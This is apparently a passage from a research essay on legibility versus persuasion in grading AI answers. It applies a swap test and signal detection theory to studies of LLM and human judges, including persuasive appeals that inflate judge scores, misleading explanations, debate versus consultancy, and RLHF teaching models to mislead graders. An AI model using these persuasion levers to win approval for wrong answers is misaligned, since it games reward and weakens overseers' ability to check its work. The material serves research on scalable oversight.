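In the earlier example of 100 answers, suppose a boast raises the true-positive rate from 80 to 90 per cent and the false-positive rate from 30 to 40 per cent. The grader accepts six more correct answers and four more wrong ones, so the boast fails the test. If numbered steps instead change the rates to 90 and 20 per cent, the grader accepts six more correct answers and four fewer wrong ones, so the steps pass. Percentage points are a crude measure when the two rates start from different levels, and signal detection theory has better ones.

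The condition uses "≥" because some features help wrong answers more than correct ones. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* mentions Davis Kingsley's warning that a strategy can also favour the bad side. Vagueness probably does this. Leaving out a calculation hides any mistake in it, which helps a wrong answer but not one whose calculation is correct.

Researchers can run the swap test without knowing what the writer intended or how the grader thinks. They only need a way to add the feature and answers they know are right or wrong. The test also measures what a developer cares about, since a feature that helps right and wrong answers equally can raise the score without making the policy more accurate. For both reasons it is the most useful of the four criteria, but it doesn't specify what to swap or which grader to use.

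A writer can copy a boast word for word from one answer to another, but pasting the calculation "6 × 4 = 24" under the answer 54 would only expose the error. If the test allowed only copying, every feature with specific content would pass, including the false price in the worked answer of 54. A fairer test pairs the wrong answer with the best steps a writer can invent for it. Soundness requires the same, and in both cases the result depends on how hard the writer tries.

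Alexander claims an advantage for logic only in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. The swap test's result, like legibility, depends on the grader and the time limit, so a developer who changes either has to run the test again.

### Explanations that suit the user

Researchers studying explanations of machine-learning models encountered a related problem before language models were common. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes *descriptive* explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or ways of thinking.

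Herman worries about having people evaluate explanations, because users tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score better by matching the user's mistake instead of the model. Researchers then publish and imitate the methods that score best, so a field can gradually adapt to users' biases without anybody intending it. Training a policy on approval works the same way, but much faster.

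One of Herman's remedies is to build the explanation in two steps. For example, researchers might first fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10 levels so that people can follow it. They can check the accuracy of the full tree without asking users for their opinions. Another remedy is to put the user's bias into the objective explicitly, with a term such as

C × Σ (y_user(x_i) − ŷ_expl(x_i))²,

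where y_user is the output the user expects for case x_i, ŷ_expl is the output the explanation predicts, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement. Researchers can then see how much weight agreement with the user receives. Herman acknowledges that it is hard to find out what users know, and that any bias left out of the formula will still have its effect.

A persuasive explanation in Herman's sense can easily pass the swap test, because the test is about whether an explanation helps a grader judge the answer, not whether it accurately describes the model, which is Herman's concern. For example, a proof that omits the author's false starts is a less accurate record of how the author found it, but it is easier to check.

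Experiments have since supported part of Herman's worry. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested explanations of image-recognition models, participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. They also preferred a model with explanations to one without. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves the user's decisions, which is much closer to the swap test. Applied to earlier studies, this approach showed that explanations reliably helped people detect deception. Explanations did little for people judging the sentiment of a text, because they added little to what people could already see. Neither result depends on how convincing people said the explanations were.

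### Five hard cases

The boast is an easy case because it can count as illegitimate under all four criteria. The table applies the criteria to five features that are harder to classify, assuming that the writer is a trained model.

| Feature | Intended to mislead? | Bypasses reasoning? | Fades once explained? | Helps wrong answers as much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated confidence | No | Partly | No | Not while it stays calibrated |
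| True but selected quotations | Unknown | No | Partly | Depends on the evidence available |
| Citations nobody opens | Unknown | Mostly | Probably | Yes |
| Clean formatting | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Depends on what it makes visible |
| Many factual claims at once | Unknown | No | Partly | Yes, if there is no time to check |

Confidence is *well calibrated* if, for example, 90 per cent of the answers a model gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Suppose the policy writes "I am sure" under 50 of its 100 answers, 45 of them correct, and "I think" under the other 50, 15 of them correct. A grader who accepts only the sure answers, without reading anything else, accepts 75 per cent of the correct answers and 12.5 per cent of the wrong ones. This separates correct answers from wrong ones much better than the 80 and 30 per cent in the original example.

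But "I am sure" fails the swap test, because this grader would accept a wrong answer with the phrase pasted under it. The habit of writing the phrase only under answers that are probably right passes the test. Training on this grader's verdicts would destroy that habit, since the policy gets more reward by writing "I am sure" every time. Alexander makes a similar point about violence. A good cause may win a fight because it has attracted more supporters, but violence works just as well for a bad cause with the same number. Confidence can likewise help a grader only because it happens to accompany right answers, and researchers who look only at existing answers won't find out what training does to that link.

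Selected quotations are harder to judge because each may be accurate. Imagine eight trials of a drug, five of which found harm and three of which did not. An answer that calls the drug safe can quote the three favourable trials without saying anything false. A person who knew about the other five would be misleading the reader, but a model may have found those three first. The grader then reasons correctly from an unrepresentative sample. Telling the grader that the quotations were selected helps only a little, because the grader still doesn't know what is missing.

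The result of the swap test depends on how much evidence the grader demands. A writer can find three quotations to support the wrong answer as easily as the right one, but can find four only for the right one. Economists have modelled what a sceptical reader should infer from quotations selected this way.

*Grounded but Misleading* (2026) examines a closely related case: security-risk explanations that cite real evidence but weaken its meaning. Participants saw the original messages and the explanations, but not the evidence that an automatic detector had picked out. This let the researchers examine whether people trust an explanation because it appears to rest on evidence.

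Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and trusted answers less when they checked the citations. A random citation can go under any answer, so it completely fails the swap test for readers who don't open it. For a grader who opens the source and reads it, a citation may be the most legible part of the answer.

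Formatting can make an answer easier to check and also make it look more careful. Numbered steps make a missing step easier to spot, and if a grader has only 45 seconds, a layout that saves reading leaves more time to check. Headings and bold type may only make an answer look careful. If they raise acceptance by the same amount for right and wrong answers, they count as illegitimate persuasion. The swap test identifies a rise in acceptance that the grader has no good reason to give, not wrongdoing by the writer.

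A dense run of factual claims can hide a false one, because a grader may not have time to check them all. The answer still looks like the opposite of empty rhetoric, since each claim can be checked. Suppose one claim in an answer is false and the grader can check three at random. The grader will miss the false one 25 per cent of the time if the answer makes four claims, and 85 per cent of the time if it makes twenty.

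In the largest study of this kind of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changes to the models' instructions by up to 27 per cent. These methods worked largely by getting the models to use more information. Where they made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

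Hackenburg and colleagues show that people can become easier to persuade while the information they receive gets worse. A developer who rewarded only persuasiveness would have had no warning of that decline. The study did not compare true and false versions of the same argument, so its results don't give ΔT and ΔF.

### Adding rhetoric to a fixed solution

Researchers can isolate the effect of rhetoric by holding an answer fixed and changing only the persuasive language around it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues did this with wrong solutions to maths problems in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025). They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to college-level problems. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that each solution had a coherent line of reasoning. Fourteen language-model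 judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive sentences.

The added sentences left the mathematics unchanged and used seven kinds of appeal based on Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: appeals to the judge's supposed past verdicts, popular agreement, expert approval and the judge's identity as a logical model, along with flattery, requests for sympathy and mentions of the writer's effort.

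For four of the judges, Hwang and colleagues counted how often each of seven appeals raised the average score on a benchmark. Appeals to the writer's effort raised it in 23 of 24 cases, appeals to past verdicts in 22, and appeals for sympathy in only 7. When appeals to past verdicts worked, they raised scores by an average of 3.55 per cent, the largest effect of any appeal. The average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave on one benchmark rose by 8 per cent, from 3.88 to 4.19. The average from LLaMA 3.2 1B, a very small model, rose by 53 per cent in one exceptional case.

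These averages include only cases where the score went up. Some judges marked solutions down for the same sentences. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six benchmarks when a solution claimed that most people agreed with it. Averaged over the seven appeals and six benchmarks, the added sentences lowered GPT-4o's scores by about 0.7 per cent. But a policy in training would learn to use the appeals that raise its scores rather than using all seven equally, and GPT-4o still gave higher scores on five of the six benchmarks when the writer mentioned effort.

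Larger judges were not reliably more resistant to the appeals. Combining two appeals had a stronger effect than using one, and the most effective pair raised the scores given by Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized judge, by 6 to 11 per cent. When the same judge compared two solutions side by side, solution A's win rate rose from 36 to 42 per cent if it included an appeal to past verdicts. Most of that gain came from comparisons that had been ties.

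On one benchmark, Hwang and colleagues warned Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The warning reduced the effect of some appeals, including those to past verdicts, but not that of appeals to effort or identity. Under the disclosure criterion, the appeals that still worked would have a better claim to legitimacy, although they are just as irrelevant to the maths. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make the bias worse, because the judge repeated the persuasive language in its justification. So the rhetoric sometimes worked through the judge's reasoning rather than bypassing it.

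The judges had larger problems than susceptibility to rhetoric. Even before the persuasive sentences were added, GPT-3.5-turbo gave these wrong solutions average scores between 3.88 and 4.40 out of 5. Its grading criteria included clarity and completeness, so a wrong solution could fairly earn some marks, but hardly that many. The experiment used no correct solutions, so it measures something like ΔF and leaves ΔT unknown. The added sentences are unrelated to the maths, so they would probably raise the scores of correct solutions about as much, but that is a guess.

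*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), which tests how language models respond when a user disagrees with them, comes much closer to a full swap test. Kim and Khashabi gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. When a model's answer differed from another model's, they presented the other answer as a challenge. The original answer was right and the challenge wrong in about half the cases, and the reverse was true in the rest.

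The challenges varied in style. Formal challenges asked the model to assess the other model's full reasoning, half of it, or only its answer. Casual challenges asked whether the model was sure and suggested the other answer, made a short specific objection, or flatly asserted the other answer. In a separate condition, the model saw both answers side by side and picked the better one.

The *persuasion rate* is the share of all challenges that the model accepted. The *correction rate* is the share of correct challenges it accepted minus the share of incorrect challenges it accepted. This is the model's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate as a grader of challenges. The table gives averages over the eight models as percentages, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

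| Style | Persuasion rate | Right challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 43.6 | 55.7 | 31.1 | 24.6 |
| Casual: "are you sure?" | 53.8 | 64.5 | 42.5 | 22.0 |
| Formal: full reasoning | 56.1 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 21.1 |
| Casual: short objection | 48.6 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 20.8 |
| Formal: half the reasoning | 43.3 | 51.9 | 34.3 | 17.6 |
| Casual: flat assertion | 84.5 | 92.9 | 75.7 | 17.1 |
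| Formal: answer only | 24.1 | 31.7 | 16.4 | 15.2 |

The flat assertion was by far the most persuasive style and had one of the lowest correction rates. Neither it nor the formal answer without reasoning contains any evidence, yet switching from the formal answer to the flat assertion raised acceptance of right challenges by 61 percentage points and of wrong ones by 59. This is very close to what the swap test predicts for pure persuasion. Adding full reasoning to the formal answer raised acceptance of right challenges by 35 points and of wrong ones by 29. Reasoning passes the test, but it helped wrong challenges far more than one might hope.

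The comparison has limitations. Only the formal version included an instruction for the model to consider its earlier analysis, so the instructions differed as well as the tone. The models were also deciding whether to give up their own answers, which may differ from grading someone else's work. The questions were all multiple choice, so a model could switch answers by changing one letter.

The models also responded to the quality of the arguments. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenge's reasoning scored 0.89 points higher than the original's when the challenge succeeded and 2.58 points lower when it failed. Gemini may itself have been open to persuasion, so these scores are only a rough guide to quality.

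Seven of the eight models accepted fewer challenges when the competing answers were shown side by side than when a user presented the same full reasoning as a rebuttal. GPT-4o mini accepted more. Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model's mistake start a new session and ask the model to evaluate the competing answers.

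## Measuring whether a change helps the grader or only raises scores

The swap test compares changes in percentage points, which can mislead when a grader already accepts nearly everything or almost nothing. If the share of correct answers a grader accepts rises ten points from 50 to 60 per cent, the grader has removed a fifth of its mistakes on them, but the same rise from 89 to 99 per cent removes ten elevenths. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, offers a better scale. It also separates how well a grader distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts answers in general.

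### Discrimination and leniency

The theory assumes that each answer gives the grader an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the grader accepts the answer if this impression is strong enough. Impressions vary, so some wrong answers look better than some correct ones. The usual version assumes that the impressions from correct answers and from wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width but the one for wrong answers has a lower average.

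*Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Leniency*, written c, is the position of the grader's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. When c = 0, the share of correct answers the grader rejects equals the share of wrong answers it accepts. A negative c means a more lenient grader.

Researchers can't see impressions, but they can work back from the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR). Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the peaks lie at d′/2 and −d′/2 and the cut-off lies at c. The share of each curve above the cut-off then gives

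z(TPR) = d′/2 − c and z(FPR) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives discrimination, and adding them gives leniency:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −(z(TPR) + z(FPR)) / 2.

A grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however strict it is.

### Three ways to rewrite the same answers

Suppose a policy writes 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and a grader accepts 70 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. A developer rewrites all 200 in three styles without changing any final answer. In the table, grader accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and average approval is the share of answers that the grader accepts.

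| Style | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | c | Grader accuracy | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% | 50% |
| Rewrite A | 85 | 15 | 2.07 | 0.00 | 85% | 50% |
| Rewrite B | 85 | 50 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Rewrite C | 95 | 60 | 1.39 | −0.95 | 67.5% | 77.5% |

Rewrite A makes the answers more legible, and the grader makes half as many mistakes. It accepts 15 more correct answers and 15 fewer wrong ones, so average approval stays the same. A developer who compared styles by approval alone would see no difference between A and the original.

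Rewrite B fits the pattern of illegitimate persuasion in these measures, because it raises approval by 17.5 points but leaves d′ unchanged, apart from rounding. The grader could have produced almost the same verdicts on the original answers by lowering its cut-off.

Rewrite C is harder to classify. It fails the swap test because it adds 30 points to the false-positive rate and only 25 to the true-positive rate, and it makes the grader slightly less accurate, but it also raises d′. If the grader's cut-off were moved back to the midpoint, the grader would accept about 76 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones, which is better than its result with the original. C gives the grader useful information but also makes it far too lenient, so C is an improvement only if the developer can make the grader stricter.

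The scale's assumption about bell curves is a weakness, especially when rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. Kim and Khashabi's average rates give a d′ of 0.50 for a formal answer without reasoning, 0.54 for one with full reasoning and 0.77 for a flat assertion. The flat assertion was close to pure persuasion by the swap test, so it is unlikely to have helped the models tell right from wrong. Its high d′ more likely arose because the curves fit badly when a model accepts over 90 per cent of right challenges, or because averaging over eight different models distorted the result. Researchers can check the assumption by collecting graded verdicts, such as "probably correct" and "definitely correct", and calculating d′ at each possible cut-off.

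### How far approval overstates accuracy

Developers often read the share of accepted answers as an estimate of how accurate the policy is. How far off is it? Let a be the policy's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. The grader accepts a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so

acceptance = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

acceptance − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR).

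The gap is therefore the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by the grader, minus the share that are correct but rejected. The two kinds of mistake can cancel. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the grader accepted 12 wrong ones and rejected 12 correct ones, so its approval rate matched the policy's accuracy, at 60 per cent, although 24 of its verdicts were mistaken. With the three rewrites, half the answers are correct, and the gap is zero for A, 17.5 points for B and 27.5 points for C.

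The gap also depends on how accurate the policy is. A grader with B's rates would overstate the accuracy of a policy that is right 10 per cent of the time by 43.5 points, but understate the accuracy of one that is right 90 per cent of the time by 8.5 points. The gap may therefore shrink during training just because the policy has improved.

### Adding explanations to fixed answers

Comparing d′ before and after training is risky because a better policy tends to leave subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch even if its style hasn't changed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the answers fixed, as Hwang and colleagues did.

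Human-computer interaction researchers were measuring this before anyone trained language models on approval at scale. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people work on three sets of decision problems with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Earlier researchers had found that explanations improved joint decisions only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. In this study, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations added nothing to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right, as in rewrite B.

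Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found much the same with language models as graders. Their 14 judges could all read images and text. The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 correctly and 96 wrongly. The judges saw the image, question and answer, without an answer key, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

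In some judgments, the grader received only the answer. In others, it also received a plain explanation that GPT-5.4 mini had written to justify the answer, the reasoning it had written while answering, or that reasoning rewritten using one of 41 persuasion techniques. As controls, the researchers used vacuous text that mentioned "key visual elements" without naming any, and reasoning from a different question. The table converts their results to acceptance rates.

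| Text with the answer | Correct accepted (%) | Wrong accepted (%) | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 57.6 | – | – |
| Plain explanation | 87.4 | 70.3 | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| Original reasoning | 88.3 | 71.4 | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive rewrite | 87.4 | 70.1 | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| Vacuous text | 74.9 | 54.5 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Borrowed reasoning | 46.0 | 25.5 | +0.05 | +0.95 |

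Explanations made the judges clearly more lenient. Plain ones also fail the swap test on average, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 12.7 points and of correct ones by 10.7. The changes in d′ were small, but the study can't rule out a useful gain or a real loss in discrimination. The 95 per cent interval for the change with plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and the average rates without an explanation put d′ at only about 0.5. Individual judges' figures are noisier. GPT-5.4 mini, which was also one of the judges, rejected just 2 of the 84 correct answers when it saw the original reasoning, and one more rejection would have halved its measured gain in d′.

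With explanations added, the judges' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7, because they also accepted more correct answers, which offset most of their new mistakes. Their approval rate rose much more. The average rates imply that they accepted about 67 per cent of the answers without explanations and 78 per cent with plain ones, although only 47 per cent were correct. A developer using these judges to evaluate GPT-5.4 mini could have gained 12 points of apparent accuracy by asking the model to explain its answers.

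Explanations also overturned confident verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing it without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36 to 39 per cent of the time when a plausible explanation was added. It accepted the answer 10 per cent of the time when the added text was vacuous, which gives some idea of how often verdicts flip for reasons unrelated to the content.

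Three models rated each of the 41 techniques for rhetoric, meaning how much it relied on means other than describing the evidence. The ratings had no correlation with how far the technique raised acceptance of wrong answers. Threats and dense factual detail, at opposite ends of the rhetoric scale, had almost equal effects. But every rewrite had to keep the original reasoning, so the judges always saw support for the particular answer, and this support probably caused most of the increase in acceptance. Vacuous text, which resembles the boast under the price of 54 pounds, made the judges slightly stricter. Filters that look for flattery or boasting would miss most of the effect that Cai and colleagues measured.

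Results also vary widely between judges, which the averages don't show. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, went from accepting 58 per cent of wrong answers to 90 per cent with plain explanations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted slightly fewer than before. For Gemma 3-27B, GPT-5.4 mini's original reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 24 points and of wrong ones by 8, a substantial gain in d′ of 0.66. The same reasoning can therefore be legible to one grader and mostly persuasive to another, as the definition of legibility suggests.

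Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges with little or no reasoning before the verdict, but they also asked six open models to reason step by step first. Explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 for immediate verdicts. The effect grew to between 0.20 and 0.23 when the explanation and answer formed one continuous response, which is how graders usually see them.

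### Pointing to the evidence

Explanations that show the judge where to look are more promising. In another test, Cai and colleagues used 120 questions about objects in photographs, each with one right and one wrong answer. For some judgments, the plain explanation came with a red box around the object that the answer named.

When answers came without explanations, 12 judges accepted 86.3 per cent of the right ones and 27.0 per cent of the wrong ones. Plain explanations raised these figures to 96.0 and 42.5 per cent. Adding the box left acceptance of right answers nearly unchanged, at 96.4 per cent, but raised acceptance of wrong ones to 49.7 per cent.

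Plain explanations here resemble rewrite C. With them, the d′ calculated from the average rates rises from about 1.7 to 1.9, but accuracy falls from 80 to 77 per cent because the judges become so lenient. With the box, accuracy falls further, to 73 per cent.

The result is disappointing because a box should make a wrong answer easier to expose. Anil and colleagues' verifier learned to check where its prover pointed, but it had trained against that prover. The judges in Cai and colleagues' study had no such training, and they seem to have treated the box partly as a sign that somebody had already found the object.

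### Warning the judge

Cai and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. With persuasive explanations, these judges accepted 75.6 per cent of wrong answers, up from 59.8 per cent without explanations.

| Added instruction | Correct accepted (%) | Wrong accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 75.6 |
| Be conservative in accepting answers | 85.7 | 69.6 |
| Work out your own answer before judging | 86.7 | 72.5 |
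| The explanation may bias you | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 88.2 | 75.8 |

None of the instructions brought the average back to 59.8 per cent. The average rates give a d′ close to 0.5 in every row, so the instructions that helped did so mainly by making the judges stricter. For example, telling Gemma 3-12B to be conservative cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 74 to 52 per cent and of correct ones from 90 to 75 per cent, but its d′ stayed at 0.64. The instruction did not make it better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, though a stricter grader may still be useful when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

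Working out the answer first helped little. A separate test on 70 easy questions suggests that knowing the answer isn't always enough to make a judge reject a wrong one. The judges answered 93 per cent of these questions correctly when asked directly, but they accepted 16 per cent of deliberately wrong answers presented without an explanation and between 22 and 23 per cent of those presented with a persuasive one.

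### People with a persuasive adviser

A chatbot can respond to doubts, unlike a written explanation, and this could help a person test a claim or help the chatbot defend a false one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, had instructions to argue for one of the two answers, right or wrong. People's true-positive rate as graders is how often they switch answers when the adviser disagrees with them and is right, and their false-positive rate is how often they switch when it disagrees and is wrong. Jones and colleagues call the difference between the two rates a *truth advantage*.

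In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the person had felt unsure about. The adviser, GPT-4.5, persuaded people 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. People's average confidence in their answers rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it.

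However, whether the adviser is right matters more for people who start out sure. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements with language models from all four experiments, choosing conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether it was now right. People switched to the adviser's answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 71 per cent when it was wrong. Their statistical model puts this gap at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 per cent confident and about 17 points for those who were 90 per cent confident. The predicted rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.04 and 0.49.

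Most of this advantage came from people who were confident and correct. They were harder to mislead, presumably because they could check the adviser's claims against what they knew. But confidence is a poor guide to who has that knowledge, because 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People also tend to consult a chatbot, or to need help grading, on questions where they are unsure.

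Part of the truth advantage comes from language-model advisers abandoning their assigned position, rather than from better arguments. They did this in 8 per cent of the conversations where the position was false and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. When such conversations were excluded from the pooled comparison, the overall advantage just missed statistical significance, although the link with confidence remained. A model's true position was also the one it would normally have chosen, so it may simply argue better for what it already tends to say. If so, the advantage would disappear on questions where the model is mistaken, which are the ones where a grader most needs it.

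Conversation seems to matter. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer. Among those who never learned the real answers, 25 per cent switched to a right answer and 32 per cent to a wrong one, compared with 81 and 48 per cent with conversation. These figures combine the first four questions, where each adviser was always right or always wrong, so trust built up along the way could have contributed. On the first question alone, the gap was only 65 to 59 per cent.

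The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded people of right answers 78 per cent of the time and of wrong ones 63 per cent, a truth advantage that fell just short of statistical significance. Human advisers persuaded people 65 and 33 per cent of the time. These rates give d′ values of 0.44 for people judging GPT-5 and 0.83 for people judging other people. GPT-5 also made people much more willing to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. The difference between GPT-5's truth advantage and the human advisers' could still be due to chance. Human advisers did worst, at 26 per cent, when defending a false answer they had earlier rejected themselves, so they may have struggled with lying as much as with the quality of the available arguments.

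People relied less on a bad adviser when they learned the right answers. In the first experiment, where participants saw the answer after each conversation, 61 per cent still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times running, compared with 95 per cent for one that had been right each time. In the second experiment, which gave no such feedback, the figures were 89 and 90 per cent. A grader that never learns which answers it wrongly accepted is unlikely to notice that it has become too lenient.

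The participants had no financial reason to be accurate, and most were undergraduates. Paid expert graders might do better, though people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

### When the other side can reply

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that a more persuasive writer does not always make a worse-informed grader, despite what the studies above might suggest. Judges chose between two possible answers to questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. In *consultancy*, one model that had read the story argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. In *debate*, two such models argued for opposite answers. Both formats had three rounds and a limit of 900 words, and software marked which quotations appeared in the story.

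| | Model judges (% correct) | Human judges (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

The consultant is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy in consultancy equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. An accuracy of 54 per cent therefore means that model judges accepted the consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

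Khan and colleagues then made the writers more persuasive without using the correct answers. They sampled up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model, which also couldn't see the story, rated most convincing. Some writers also revised their arguments in response to criticism. Judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, but it rose as debaters became more persuasive. In a tournament of 20 debaters judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger ones also had a larger advantage when assigned the correct answer.

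Signal detection theory explains part of the difference. A judge who must pick one of two answers can't be lenient to both. If the judge's impressions of the two answers are independent, the probability of picking the right one is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. This probability doesn't depend on leniency. The invented grader would pick correctly about 77 per cent of the time with either the original answers or rewrite B, so B's persuasion would have no effect. The figure would be 84 per cent with rewrite C and 93 per cent with A.

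This explains why persuasion does no harm in a debate, but accuracy can rise only if d′ rises too. Khan and colleagues take the result as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying in these debates. A debater with the right answer can quote passages that support it and point out what an opponent's quotation leaves out. Both depend on a text that contains the answer and on software that verifies quotations. A dispute over a medical judgement or a research plan may have nothing comparable.

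Later evidence bears more on consultancy than on debate. Jones and colleagues used a single adviser, a setup close to consultancy. They suggest that GPT-5's truth advantage may have been small because a strong persuader can make either side sound convincing, as Khan and colleagues found for consultants. Jones and colleagues compared only two kinds of adviser, so this explanation is plausible but not established. They also propose testing debate on factual questions like theirs.

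### Known answers and deliberate errors

Without ground truth, a developer can observe only the approval rate, which depends on the policy's accuracy and the grader's two error rates, all unknown. Rewrite B has an approval rate of 67.5 per cent with half the answers correct. The approval rate would be the same if the grader still accepted 70 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, but the policy's accuracy had risen from 50 to 94 per cent.

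Error rates on questions with known answers may not carry over to other questions, even in neighbouring subjects. In Cai and colleagues' study, plain explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points on charts and by 21 points on pictures chosen to induce false descriptions. The known answers can also be wrong. Four people checked a sample of 59 of the study's questions, and a majority agreed with the official answer on 93 per cent of them. Mislabelled answers make any grader look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than it is, though they distort a comparison less when the answers stay the same.

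A harder problem is that most errors in such tests are ordinary mistakes, not answers optimized to persuade. GPT-5.4 mini made the 96 wrong answers in the main test by mistake, and the model that defended them was not rewarded for fooling a judge. Even the deliberately wrong answers on easy questions were single attempts, with no training to make them more convincing. Khan and colleagues did select arguments for persuasiveness, but choosing from 16 samples is a weak search compared with thousands of rounds of training.

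The false-positive rate on ordinary errors is only a lower limit on the rate a capable deceiver can achieve, since a deceiver can always submit an ordinary error. Suppose the grader has a d′ of 2.07 when reading rewrite A, and a policy then learns to write wrong answers that the grader accepts 60 per cent of the time. If the grader still accepts 85 per cent of correct answers, its d′ drops to 0.78, which is lower than its d′ on the original answers that A was meant to improve.

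## What a model learns when approval is the only reward

Training on approval is a search for answers that the grader accepts, and how much the policy gains from being right depends on how well the grader can check. If the policy's accuracy rises by Δa while its style stays the same, its approval rate rises by

Δa × (TPR − FPR).

The grader in the earlier example of 100 answers accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so ten more points of accuracy raise the policy's approval by five points. Wording that raises both acceptance rates by five points has the same effect and may be far easier to learn. If the grader can't check the answers at all, the two rates are equal, so greater accuracy no longer raises approval, but persuasive wording still does.

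Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to persuade people with misleading answers when developers reward only approval. They call this *unintended sophistry*. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by prompting or training them to deceive.

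### A reading task and a programming task

Each question in the reading task was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Several people with no time limit had determined which was correct. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to choose an answer and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained it separately with two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. The general one had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.

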